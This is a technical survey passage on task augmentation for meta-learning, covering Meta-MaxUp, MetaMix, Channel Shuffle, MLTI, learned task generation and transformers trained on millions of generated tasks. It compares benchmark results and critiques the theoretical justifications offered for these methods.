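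But the comparison is not a clean test of tasks against queries, because the table shows that the best place to apply a transformation depends on the transformation. Rotation, for example, did better on whole classes than on queries. The benchmark also has 7.6 million groups of classes and no obvious shortage of tasks, so new ones may have added little. The same experiment could give a different result in a field with a few dozen tasks.

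The gains from query CutMix and rotated classes did not add up either. Together they reached 75.74%, slightly below CutMix alone, though the difference is well within the margin of error. In the 5-shot setting the combination was 0.4 points ahead, which is also close to the margin of error. Rotated classes and mixed queries seem to reduce much the same overfitting, at least on this benchmark.

### Training on the hardest version

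Combining augmentations by hand didn't help much, so Ni and colleagues let the loss choose among them. They adapted MaxUp, a rule for ordinary classifiers that trains on whichever altered copy of an image has the highest loss. Their version, Meta-MaxUp, applies the rule to tasks:

1. Draw a task, and draw $m$ augmentations at random from a fixed pool. One might be CutMix on the queries, and another might combine CutMix with rotated classes.
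2. Apply each augmentation to the task separately, adapt the model to each altered support set, and compute the loss on each altered query set.
3. Keep the version with the highest query loss, and update the shared weights on that version alone.

Written as an objective, this is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\max_{M} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Adapt}(\theta, M(S));\, M(Q)\big)\right],$$

where $T = (S, Q)$ is a task and $M$ ranges over the augmentations. With $m = 4$, each task needs four forward passes but only one backward pass. Training R2-D2 with ResNet-12 took 8.2 hours instead of 3.2.

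On the same CIFAR-FS tasks, the results depended on both the pool and the number of versions:

| Pool | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix on queries only | 75.97% | 74.93% | 75.08% |
| Large and varied | 75.44% | 76.59% | 76.99% |

Choosing the hardest of several CutMix versions lowered accuracy by about a point. Choosing the hardest version from a varied pool of augmentations raised accuracy by 1.5 points compared with choosing at random from the same pool. A version can have a high loss because it exposes a weakness in the model or because the augmentation has spoiled the image. A varied pool may offer more of the first kind.

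The 76.99% is the highest of twelve settings and only one point above plain query CutMix, so the selection rule added little. It added more for prototypical networks, where Meta-MaxUp reached 76.05% and the fixed combination of CutMix and rotation reached 74.30%. For R2-D2 on *mini*ImageNet, the fixed combination was slightly better than Meta-MaxUp (65.54% against 65.15%). Both were about five points above the baseline, so most of the gain on that benchmark came from the augmentations, not the selection rule.

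A more recent test comes from Wang and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2025. They trained prototypical networks from scratch on bird photographs and *mini*ImageNet, and compared ordinary image augmentation with rotated classes and Meta-MaxUp. Accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks was:

| | Image augmentation | Rotated classes | Meta-MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 4-layer network | 55.2% | 57.6% | 59.8% |
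| Birds, 10-layer network | 71.6% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| *mini*ImageNet, 4-layer network | 44.8% | 42.6% | 45.5% |
| *mini*ImageNet, 10-layer network | 51.7% | 56.3% | 57.5% |

The order is the same as in the older experiments, except that rotated classes did worse than ordinary augmentation for the small network on *mini*ImageNet. The same happened in the 5-shot setting, where they lost two points. Liu, Chao and Lin suspected that their method needs a larger network because the rotated classes take up some of its capacity. The 2025 results support this on *mini*ImageNet, but on the bird dataset even the small network improved with rotated classes.

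Shot augmentation is the mode that needs no retraining. Ni and colleagues added flipped copies of the support images at test time to a model they had already trained, which raised 1-shot accuracy by about two points. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) also keeps the model fixed, but it uses generated images and averages their embeddings with that of the original image, which gets half the weight. Its baselines still include Meta-MaxUp. Shot augmentation makes no new tasks, but it gives the model a steadier estimate of what one class looks like.

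### When the test images look different

A model trained with stronger augmentation might only be better at tasks that resemble its training tasks. To check, Ni and colleagues used Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets. They trained only on its ImageNet photographs and tested on all ten, mostly with five support images per class. These are some of the results for R2-D2:

| Test images | Baseline | CutMix and rotated classes | Meta-MaxUp |
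|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 54.3% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Textures | 63.5% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Doodles (Quick Draw) | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | 84.0% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 97.5% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

Meta-MaxUp raised accuracy by about three points on average across the ten datasets. Ni and colleagues write that accuracy improved on every dataset except Omniglot, but it also fell on traffic signs by 0.4 points, about one standard error.

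The drop on Omniglot looks small because accuracy was already so high. Meta-MaxUp raised the error rate from 2.5% to 3.3%, an increase of nearly a third, and the fixed combination raised it by more than half. Ni and colleagues explain that handwritten letters do not survive strong augmentation. But the network never trained on letters, so the harm must come from what it learned on photographs. It can't be a general weakness with line drawings, since accuracy on doodles rose by more than four points. A doodle of a cat is still recognizable with a piece missing, but two letters can differ by a single stroke. This may be why robustness to missing pieces helps with doodles and hurts with letters.

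An augmentation can also be designed for the expected difference between training and test images. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) trains on *mini*ImageNet episodes for use on other kinds of image. It leaves half of the episodes unchanged, and in each of the others it applies one random change of appearance to every support and query image. The change alters brightness, contrast, saturation and colour balance and adds noise, at a strength that grows over 50 epochs. Support and query images get the same change because they will also come from the same source at test time. Separate changes would instead train the model to match images from one source with images from another.

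### Mixing support examples into the query set

The methods so far work on images whose classes can be altered or renamed. MetaMix, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2021, also works for regression, because it makes its new examples by averaging. The inner loop runs as usual and produces an adapted model $\phi$. The method then pairs each query example $(x^q, y^q)$ with a support example $(x^s, y^s)$, draws a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes

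$$h^{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, \phi^{(l)}(x^s) + (1-\lambda)\, \phi^{(l)}(x^q), \qquad y^{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, y^s + (1-\lambda)\, y^q.$$

Here $\phi^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ of the adapted network, where $l$ is chosen at random for each task and layer 0 is the input itself. The remaining layers process $h^{\text{mix}}$, and the outer loop computes its loss against $y^{\text{mix}}$, using the mixtures in place of the query set.

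If a support compound with a measured activity of 5 gets weight $\lambda = 0.25$ and a query compound with an activity of 7 gets the remaining 0.75, the target for the mixture is 6.5. For regression, Yao and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of the draws lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so many mixtures are close to one of the original examples.

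In Ni and colleagues' terms, this is query augmentation. It changes neither the number of tasks nor the support set that the model adapts to. Yao and colleagues also prove that, for a two-layer network, the mixing acts roughly like a penalty on the adapted weights.

They tested which part of the recipe matters on the drug-activity problem. On the first of their four sets of test assays, the mean squared correlation between predictions and measurements, with ANIL as the meta-learner, was:

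| Augmentation | Mean squared correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.299 |
| Mixing examples regardless of task | 0.292 |
| Shifted labels | 0.317 |
| Mixing query examples with each other | 0.322 |
| MetaMix | 0.347 |

Mixing within the query set alone gives about half of the gain. Ignoring task boundaries removes the entire gain. MetaMix beat plain ANIL on all four sets, by 0.034 to 0.075, so the gain doesn't depend on one favorable choice of assays.

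A more telling comparison used ANIL++, a more stable variant. Averaged over the four sets, it scored 0.34 or 0.35 both with ordinary query sets and with unmixed support examples added to the query set. With MetaMix, it scored 0.38. According to Yao and colleagues, adding unmixed support examples did not help because the model had just adapted to them, so its loss on them was low and they gave the outer loop little gradient.

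### What the two criteria miss

This comparison is awkward for the two criteria that Yao and colleagues use to justify MetaMix. One of them requires an augmented query set to carry new information about the shared parameters. They prove that MetaMix meets it because anyone who knows the original queries and the mixing weights can recover the support examples from the mixtures. But adding the support examples unmixed supplies the same new information, and it did not help. The criterion is therefore too lenient here, although it was too strict for shuffled labels, which work despite failing it.

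The other criterion requires predictions to depend more on the support set than before. For MetaMix, the proven gain is

$$H(\hat{y}^s \mid \theta, x^s),$$

the uncertainty about the predicted labels of the support examples when only the shared weights and the support inputs are known. Yao and colleagues argue that this is hardly ever zero, because the shared weights are unlikely to fit the support set before adaptation. A network that has memorised completely does fit it, however, and for such a network the gain is zero. The guarantee is weakest in the case where memorisation is worst.

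The experiments give better support than the proof. On the drug data, MetaMix widened the gap between scores before and after adaptation on the test assays, as it should if the model makes more use of its support examples. In pose prediction, the evidence that MetaMix beats shifted labels is weak because the error intervals overlap with both 10 and 15 support pictures. With 15, the mean squared errors were 2.00 ± 0.15 for MetaMix and 2.15 ± 0.23 for shifted labels.

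### Borrowing features from another class

For classification, Yao and colleagues add a method that makes new classes inside the network. A layer of an image network outputs a stack of channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. Channel Shuffle replaces some of the channels of one class with those of another. For a class $c$ and a partner class $c'$ in the same task, it computes

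$$h_c^{\text{new}} = R\,h_c + (I - R)\,h_{c'},$$

where $h$ is the layer's output for an image and $R$ is a diagonal matrix of randomly drawn ones and zeros, with more ones than zeros on average. The label remains $c$. If $c$ is "dog" and $c'$ is "bus", the result is a class of dogs in which, say, channels 3, 17 and 40 come from buses.

The support and query sets use the same matrix $R$, for the same reason that they must use the same random renumbering. If the swapped channels differed between the two sets, the support examples would no longer show what the altered class looks like. Channel Shuffle is therefore a form of task augmentation, and Yao and colleagues feed its output into MetaMix.

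They tested the methods on *mini*ImageNet with fixed labels, which is a deliberate handicap. Their appendix repeats the test with the usual shuffled labels. Accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks with MAML was:

| | Fixed labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| with Channel Shuffle | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| with MetaMix | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| with both | 39.3% | 50.4% |

The two methods together gained 6.3 points with fixed labels and 1.7 with shuffled labels, and the smaller gain could be noise because the confidence intervals are about ±1.8 points. Shuffling alone, which takes no extra computation, improved plain MAML by 15.8 points and left it more than nine points ahead of the best augmented model with fixed labels. The fixed-label results are a useful model of problems whose labels can't be shuffled, but they overstate what MetaMix adds to an ordinary few-shot classifier.

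Wang and colleagues' comparison with first-order MAML gives a firmer estimate for shuffled labels. Across their four 1-shot settings, MetaMix gained 1.2 to 3.6 points over plain image augmentation, with smaller gains on *mini*ImageNet than on the bird photographs.

Yao and colleagues also explain in their appendix why their Omniglot result for plain MAML with fixed labels differs by 80 points from that of Yin and colleagues. The two groups used different networks. When Yao and colleagues tried the deeper one, part of which stays fixed during the inner loop, it classified 98.6% of training queries correctly before any adaptation but only 8.8% of test queries correctly after adaptation. The shallow network scored 14.4% and 87.4%. The same data can therefore produce severe memorisation or very little, depending on how much the network can store outside the part that adapts.

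### Two versions of the same task

All these methods add altered tasks or queries to the training objective. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2025) instead uses altered tasks for comparison. It addresses training sets that combine several datasets, such as birds, aircraft and fungi. Shared weights handle such different tasks badly, so several existing methods adjust the model using a vector that summarises the task. The better this vector reflects the dataset, the better the adjustment.

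To improve the vector, they borrow a technique from representation learning on images. It makes two altered versions of each image and trains a network to give them similar embeddings while keeping other images apart. Here a task takes the place of the image. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors for two versions of one task, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

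where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other versions in the batch. With four tasks, there are eight versions, so each has one partner and six strangers. If the partner's similarity is 0.9, the strangers' is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.79. If all seven are equally similar, it is 1.95.

Topollai and Choromanska tried three ways of making the versions, and measured how often a simple linear classifier could name a task's dataset from its vector:

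| How the two versions differ | Dataset identified | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no contrastive training | 86.6% | 56.6% |
| class numbers | 80.8% | 56.5% |
| altered support images | 93.4% | 56.8% |
| support examples swapped for query examples of the same class | 99.1% | 57.6% |

The accuracy column is for MMAML, a MAML variant with a task vector, on 5-way 1-shot tasks from three datasets. Renumbering made the vectors worse because the two versions contain the same pictures, so the network can match their vectors without learning anything about the task. An augmentation can therefore prevent memorisation, as renumbering does, and still be useless for learning what a task is about.

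Swapping examples worked best, and it has no close counterpart for images. Drawing another sample from a task gives a genuine second version of it, whereas an image has to be altered to get one. Topollai and Choromanska list the need for separate support and query examples as a limitation, since some meta-learning methods don't use that split.

Accuracy rose by only one point for MMAML and about two for another method, TSA-MAML. Tri-M normally has to know which dataset each training task comes from. On Meta-Dataset, contrastive training removed that requirement, and Tri-M's average accuracy stayed at 71.4%.

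## Can new tasks be made by mixing existing ones?

Rotation and Channel Shuffle make new classes within one task. Task interpolation builds a new task out of two. Its standard form is MLTI, short for meta-learning with task interpolation, from Yao and colleagues. (Yao also led the separate work on MetaMix, which mixes a task's support examples into its own query set.) MLTI prepares each training episode as follows:

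1. Draw two training tasks, $i$ and $j$, each with a support set and a query set. The same task may come up twice.
2. Pick one layer of the network at random, counting the input as layer 0. With MAML, pick only from the layers that the inner loop leaves unchanged.
3. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
4. Run the examples of both tasks up to that layer, giving features $h$, and mix support with support and query with query:
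$$\tilde h^{S} = \lambda h_i^{S} + (1-\lambda)h_j^{S}, \qquad \tilde h^{Q} = \lambda h_i^{Q} + (1-\lambda)h_j^{Q}.$$
5. Adapt the model to the mixed support set and compute the outer-loop loss on the mixed query set. The mixed episode replaces the original one.

On photographs, CutMix takes the place of the average in step 4.

How the labels are handled depends on whether the tasks share a label space. In pose prediction they do, since every label is an angle, so MLTI mixes the labels with the same weight as the features. If $\lambda = 0.25$, a picture labelled 2 and a picture labelled 6 give a blend labelled 5. Each object's labels depend on its hidden reference orientation, so the mixed labels correspond to a reference between those of the two objects (unless the angles wrap around). Neither object has that reference, so a network can't rely on having memorized it.

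In *mini*ImageNet, class number 3 may be a dog in one task and a piano in another, so averaging the class numbers would be meaningless. MLTI instead pairs classes from the two tasks and treats each mixed pair as a new class. In the paper's example, two 3-way tasks with classes $(i_1, i_2, i_3)$ and $(j_1, j_2, j_3)$ can produce a 3-way task whose classes are $i_1$ mixed with $j_2$, $i_2$ with $j_3$, and $i_3$ with $j_1$. If the first task has dog, teapot and violin and the second has owl, bus and piano, the new classes are dog-bus, teapot-piano and violin-owl. Prototypical networks use class pairing even when the tasks share a label space, because a prototype can't be the average of examples with fractional labels.

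Mixing within tasks can't produce all the tasks that MLTI can. With 2-way tasks and only three training classes (dogs, teapots and violins), it can blend dogs with teapots and dogs with violins, but unlike MLTI, it never produces a task where the model must tell those two blends apart. With 12 training classes, there are 66 pairs to blend.

### Mixing as a penalty on the weights

The theory of mixing describes it as a penalty on weights, not as a supply of additional tasks. It concerns a small network in which a shared layer turns an example into features $h$, and a task-specific vector $\phi$ turns the features into an output $\phi^\top h$. Suppose the features are shifted so that they average zero. Mixing an example with a random partner $h'$ gives $\lambda h + (1-\lambda)h'$. Dividing by $\lambda$, which only rescales the output, leaves

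$$h + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,h'.$$

This is the original example plus noise, where the noise is a scaled copy of another example. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't shift the output on average, but it does make the output vary, and the squared error rises by the variance. For MetaMix, Yao and colleagues prove that to second order the loss on the mixed examples equals

$$\text{loss on the original examples} + c\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi,$$

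where $\Sigma$ is the average of $h'h'^\top$ over the possible partners, and $c$ depends only on the distribution of $\lambda$. The penalty is largest for weights on features that vary a lot. The proof uses a symmetric version of MetaMix, which pools a task's support and query examples and mixes any of them with any other. In their experiments, it gave almost the same results as the ordinary version.

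MLTI adds a penalty of the same form, but the partner can come from any task, so the penalty depends on the total variance. This is the average variance within tasks plus the variance between the tasks' averages. If a feature averages −2 in one task and +2 in another, with a variance of 1 within each, its total variance is 5. MLTI therefore penalises a weight on this feature five times as heavily as MetaMix, whose penalty depends only on the variance within tasks.

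The penalty then enters a generalisation bound. With $n$ tasks and $m$ examples per task, the bound for MetaMix limits the gap between training and test loss to

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(r+B)}{m}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{m}} + C_3\sqrt{\frac{\gamma B+1}{n}} + C_4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is an upper limit on $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, $r$ is the number of independent directions in the features, $B$ limits how far a task's average features lie from zero, and the $C$s are constants. A heavier penalty should lead to a smaller $\gamma$ and a tighter bound. MLTI's bound has a similar form. Yao and colleagues compare the variances and conclude that MLTI reduces the generalisation error more than mixing within tasks does.

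That conclusion doesn't follow, because the gap can grow even when its upper bound tightens, and the bound doesn't cover the training loss, which a heavier penalty tends to raise. A penalty strong enough to push $\phi$ to zero would close the gap, because the network would then give the same output for every input. The bound can also improve only modestly, because $\gamma$ appears in only some of its terms. In MLTI's bound, a small $\gamma$ enters as a fourth root, so cutting it to a fifth of its value lowers those terms by only a third. Mixing also doesn't increase the number of tasks $n$, which counts only the original tasks.

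The constant $c$ is also a problem because it is proportional to an average of $(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2$, a ratio that becomes huge when $\lambda$ is close to zero. The average is 3 for the Beta(2, 2) that MLTI uses on *mini*ImageNet. It is infinite for the Beta(0.5, 0.5) that MetaMix uses on the drug and pose data, and for the Beta(0.1, 0.1) that MLTI uses to mix different objects in pose prediction. The second-order formula therefore can't explain the results on those problems.

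The analysis also leaves out adaptation to the mixed classes, which is what makes MLTI a task augmentation. It holds the adapted weights $\phi$ fixed and treats the partner as noise in the examples being scored. In the algorithm, the model adapts to a support set that contains the same mixed classes, so the bus in "dog-bus" is part of what it has to learn. The proof also assumes a two-layer network with two classes or, for prototypical networks, a linear embedding.

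### When the mixed task is not a possible task

Wu, Huang and Wei raise a different objection: the mixed task may be one that the true task distribution could never produce. Wu, Huang and Wei (2022), in *Learning to generate imaginary tasks for improving generalization in meta-learning*, use the family of waves $y = w\sin x$, with $w$ between 0 and 2. Take the waves with $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, and mix them half and half:

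- The point $(\pi/2, 1)$ on one wave and $(-\pi/2, -2)$ on the other give $(0, -0.5)$.
- The point $(-\pi/2, -1)$ on one wave and $(\pi/2, 2)$ on the other give $(0, 0.5)$.

The same input now has two labels, both wrong, because every wave in the family is zero at $x = 0$. If the paired points had the same $x$, the mixture would be $y = 1.5\sin x$, which is in the family.

For linear tasks, with $y = W_1x$ and $y = W_2x$, the error can be calculated exactly. The mixed label differs from the one that the averaged task would give by

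$$\lambda(1-\lambda)(W_1 - W_2)(x_1 - x_2).$$

The error in the mixed labels is zero when the two tasks or the two inputs are the same, and it grows as both the tasks and the inputs become less alike. Mixing very different tasks therefore adds the most variety but is also the most likely to produce wrong labels.

This objection is strongest for regression. In classification without shared labels, there is no correct answer for "dog-bus" to contradict. Such a class widens the task distribution, as an upside-down car does, and could help or hurt depending on how scarce the real classes are.

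Wu and colleagues tested these methods on sine waves with varying height, frequency and phase. With ten support examples, the mean squared error was 0.93 for MAML, 0.92 with MLTI and 0.81 with MetaMix. With thirty, MLTI was slightly worse than plain MAML, 0.62 against 0.58. But training drew 240,000 tasks, and MLTI is meant for cases where tasks are scarce. Their plots of the generated tasks show MetaMix's points lying off the curve, yet MetaMix still lowered the error a little, so a few wrong labels don't necessarily cancel the benefit of mixing.

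### What mixing gained

Yao and colleagues compared MLTI with versions that mix only within tasks or only across them. RainbowMNIST consists of handwritten digits, and each task applies one combination of colour, size and rotation. Training used 16 combinations and testing used 10 others. The *mini*ImageNet test kept only 12 of the 64 training classes, and the DermNet test, on photographs of skin diseases, kept 30. The results with MAML were:

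| | Plain MAML | Mixing within tasks | Mixing across tasks | MLTI (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose prediction, mean squared error | 2.383 | 2.072 | 2.017 | 1.976 |
| RainbowMNIST, 1-shot | 57.34% | 62.57% | 65.34% | 65.92% |
| *mini*ImageNet, 12 classes, 1-shot | 38.27% | 39.31% | 39.91% | 41.58% |
| DermNet, 30 classes, 1-shot | 43.47% | 47.16% | 46.21% | 48.03% |

MLTI did best in every row, but much of its gain didn't require mixing different tasks. Mixing within tasks gave about three quarters of the improvement in pose prediction and about 60% of it on RainbowMNIST. On DermNet, mixing within tasks did better than mixing across them. For the photographs, mixing within a task meant mixing only the query set, so this result agrees with Ni and colleagues' finding that augmenting query images works well. MetaMix was also close to MLTI in pose prediction (2.064) and on RainbowMNIST (64.60%),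 where the confidence intervals overlap. Of these four tests, it trailed MLTI most on *mini*ImageNet, by about two points.

The analogy with data augmentation predicts that the benefit should shrink as real tasks become plentiful. The *mini*ImageNet results with different numbers of training classes mostly bear this out:

| Training classes | Possible groups of five | MAML, 1-shot | MAML with MLTI | Prototypical network, 5-shot | Prototypical network with MLTI |
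|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 36.09% | 38.13% | 45.10% | 51.64% |
| 12 | 792 | 38.27% | 41.58% | 50.72% | 55.34% |
| 64 | 7.6 million | 46.90% | 48.62% | 64.03% | 65.22% |

For prototypical networks, the gain fell from 6.5 points to 4.6 and then 1.2. For MAML, it was 2.0 points with 8 classes, 3.3 with 12 and 1.7 with 64. Eight classes may leave too little to mix, but the difference between 2.0 and 3.3 is uncertain because each figure has an interval of about 0.75 points. On DermNet, MAML's gain fell from 4.6 points with 30 classes to 2.7 with 150.

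In the same table, 1-shot MAML did about as well with MLTI on 8 classes as with plain training on 12, so mixing replaced roughly four real classes. With 12 classes, MLTI added 3.3 points, while plain MAML gained 8.6 points from 52 more real classes. Mixing helps when tasks are scarce, but it is a poor substitute for collecting more.

### Learning to generate tasks

Wu and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Task Up-sampling (ATU), trains a second network to turn a group of training tasks into a larger group. One part of the network's loss keeps the generated tasks close to real ones, as measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The other part rewards difficult tasks, on which the current model has a high query loss after adapting and its gradients on the support and query sets point in different directions.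 The meta-learner trains on these tasks while the generator keeps adjusting to it.

On the sine waves with ten support examples, ATU lowered MAML's error from 0.93 ± 0.18 to 0.70 ± 0.14. Without the reward for difficulty the error was 0.84, so that reward accounts for more than half of the gain. The intervals are wide because the test used only 100 waves.

A whole image task is too complex to generate from scratch, so ATU's network takes an existing task, compares each picture with three extra training pictures, and adds a learned residual image to it. This is closer to a learned distortion than to a new task. On 12-class *mini*ImageNet, ATU reached 42.60% in the 1-shot setting, against 41.58% for MLTI. Its largest improvement over MLTI was 3.8 points, on 5-shot tasks from ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images with only four training classes. In the other seven classification settings with MAML,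 the improvement was between 0.3 and 1.6 points, and with ANIL it was at most 0.34 points. The figures for plain MAML and MLTI match those in the original MLTI experiments to the last decimal, so they were probably not new runs. ATU's gain over plain MAML shrank as the number of classes grew, from about 5 points with 12 classes, but some of it remained with all 64.

Set-based Meta-Interpolation learns the mixing operation itself. Lee, Andreis and colleagues (2022), in *Set-based Meta-Interpolation for Few-Task Meta-Learning*, designed it for prototypical networks. One training step has these parts:

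1. Draw two tasks and pair their classes at random, as in MLTI.
2. Feed the features of one support example from each class of a pair into a small attention network, which returns a single vector. Average these vectors, after the remaining layers, into a prototype for the pair.
3. Leave the query examples of one task unmixed, and train the model to match each to the prototype that contains its class. A photograph of a dog should match the dog-bus prototype.
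4. Add the ordinary loss on the original task.

The attention network's weights are not trained on this loss. Every so often, the method adjusts them so that a model trained on the mixed tasks does better on separate validation tasks. This matters a great deal. On ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, training everything together gave 63.0%, which is worse than a plain prototypical network, while the two-level training gave 79.2%. Lee and colleagues also reran MLTI with prototypical networks:

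| | Plain | MLTI | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds, 5-shot | 69.05% | 70.62% | 79.22% |
| Drug metabolism, 5-shot | 63.62% | 65.44% | 72.92% |
| RainbowMNIST, 1-shot | 75.35% | 79.40% | 83.24% |
| *mini*ImageNet, 12 classes, 1-shot | 39.14% | 39.69% | 40.28% |
| Sentence pairs (GLUE-SciTail), 4-shot | 72.59% | 71.65% | 73.64% |

The set-based method helped most on sounds and on drug metabolism, where there were only three training tasks. However, it had the advantage of learning from the validation tasks, and the *mini*ImageNet test has 16 validation classes but only 12 training classes. A control that used the same attention network and validation tasks, but no mixed tasks, reached 71.5% on the sounds, so access to the validation tasks doesn't explain the gain there. A comparison with a prototypical network that also trains on the validation tasks would be more informative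 for anyone short of tasks.

MLTI looks much weaker in this table than in the original experiments. On 12-class *mini*ImageNet, Yao and colleagues reported that it raised a prototypical network's accuracy from 36.26% to 41.36%, a gain of 5.1 points. Lee and colleagues found a gain of 0.55 points, starting from a better baseline. On RainbowMNIST, Lee and colleagues' plain prototypical network scored five points higher than Yao and colleagues' did with MLTI. The gain is probably smaller partly because the original experiments mixed images with CutMix, while Lee and colleagues averaged hidden features. The choice of mixing operation may matter as much as mixing tasks at all. On the sentence pairs, MLTI did worse than plain training, though the intervals overlap.

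Lee and colleagues' ablations on the sound data fit poorly with the idea that mixing works by filling the gaps between tasks. Mixing only the support sets gave 79.2% accuracy, mixing only the query sets 78.2%, and mixing both, as MLTI does, 76.9%. Mixing the support set with random noise instead of another task gave 78.3%, almost as high as with a real task, as expected if the other task acts mainly as noise, as in the penalty analysis. On RainbowMNIST, however, mixing with noise lowered accuracy from 75.4% for the plain network to 69.6%, so the other task's content did matter there.

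### Variations on the recipe

Later methods mostly change which parts are mixed. *Self-supervised Meta-Prompt Learning with Meta-Gradient Regularization for Few-shot Generalization* (2023) keeps a task's support set unchanged and mixes only its query set with another task's. The resulting mismatch between the two sets is meant to prepare the model for new tasks whose queries differ from their examples. A curriculum adjusts the mixing to what the model can currently handle.

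*Exploiting Style Transfer-based Task Augmentation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2023) mixes several tasks at once. With two tasks, the method is the same as MLTI, and the mixtures lie on the line between the tasks. With three or more, the mixtures can fall anywhere in the region the tasks enclose. This covers more of the space, but the objection about sine waves still applies, since points inside the region may belong to no real task.

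Interpolation is also used in other settings where data or tasks are scarce. In *Task-Distributionally Robust Data-Free Meta-Learning* (2023), tasks arrive one after another, and the method stores a random selection of past ones. To keep the learner from forgetting past tasks, it replays either new combinations of their classes or mixtures of their hidden features. *Dual-level Mixup for Graph Few-shot Learning with Fewer Tasks* (2025) still uses MetaMix, MLTI and the set-based method as baselines.

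*Tune My Adam, Please!* (2025) applies mixing to a transformer that predicts the loss curve of a training run from settings such as the learning rate. The transformer was trained on runs with the same 600 settings throughout. Mixing only the loss curves of different tasks worked better than mixing the settings too. If the mixed curves came from runs with the same settings, this result would fit the formula for linear tasks, because the inputs would be the same and the mixed labels would contain no error.

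## How are tasks generated in bulk for models that learn in context?

MAML and prototypical networks have a learning procedure built in (gradient descent, in MAML's case), so training only has to tune it. A transformer that learns in context has to acquire its procedure from the training tasks, so it needs far more of them. But Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) point out in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* that labelled datasets are scarce compared with the examples inside each one, so they generated up to 33 million tasks from a single dataset.

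### The support set as part of the input

In their set-up, a task is a classification problem with ten classes, and the transformer receives 100 of its examples in a row. Item $i$ of the sequence holds the picture $x_i$ together with the label of the previous picture, $y_{i-1}$. The model outputs a guess for $y_i$, and the next item contains the right answer. Attention lets each position draw on all earlier ones, so the guess for the hundredth picture can use 99 labelled examples. Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions,

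$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{100} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},\, x_j),\; y_j\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is a sequence of examples from one task and $D_{1:j-1}$ is the part before position $j$.

Each example in the sequence is first a query and then a support example for those that follow. There is therefore no fixed split into support and query sets, and a single sequence trains the model on support sets of every size from 0 to 99. At test time the weights stay fixed, so what the model learns about a new task exists only in its activations, the intermediate results that attention keeps for every earlier position.

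When Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures, the size of this memory predicted performance much better than the number of weights. An LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into one vector, reached 25% accuracy on tasks where the transformer reached 74%.

### Millions of tasks from one dataset

Kirsch and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made each task in two steps:

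1. Draw a square matrix $A$ of random numbers, and multiply every picture, written as a list of $N$ pixel values, by it. The entries come from a normal distribution with variance $1/N$.
2. Draw a random permutation of the ten labels, and relabel every picture accordingly.

The projected pictures look like noise to a person, but they keep the structure that a classifier needs. On average, the projection preserves the squared distance between two pictures, and with 3,072 pixel values the typical deviation is under 3%, so two sevens that were close together stay close together. These tasks are augmented rather than invented, since a real dataset still determines which pictures belong together.

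Permuting labels does not by itself prevent memorisation here, although renumbering them does for MAML. Each task pairs one permutation with one projection, and a network can recognise the projection from the picture. With few tasks, it can store which permutation goes with which projection and answer from the picture alone. Kirsch and colleagues showed this with an ordinary classifier that saw one picture at a time and no labelled examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size.

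To find out what the transformer had learned, they trained it on different numbers of tasks and measured how much its accuracy improved between the first and last guess of a sequence. It behaved in three ways:

| Number of training tasks | Improves on training tasks | Improves on new projections of the same dataset | Improves on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | no, already accurate at the first guess | no | no |
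| middle | yes | no | no |
| high | yes | yes | yes |

With an intermediate number of training tasks, the model uses the examples to identify which memorized task it has been given, which is a case of learner overfitting.

When trained on enough tasks, a transformer switches from memorising them to learning from the examples in its context. This took at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192, tasks and a large enough network. The switch probably happens because memorising takes more storage with every added task, while a general way of learning takes the same amount however many tasks there are. Runs near the boundary fit this explanation. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer with 32 random seeds at each task count. The loss of the memorising runs rose with the number of tasks, until at around 6,000 tasks some runs found a solution with a lower loss that also worked on new tasks. At higher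 counts every run found this solution, and almost no run ended between it and memorising.

The learned procedure worked on datasets that were not used in training. The next table shows the accuracy of meta-learners trained only on transformed MNIST digits, measured on the hundredth example after 99 labelled ones. Random guessing gives 10%.

| | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | Objects (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) |
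|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Gradient descent from scratch | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
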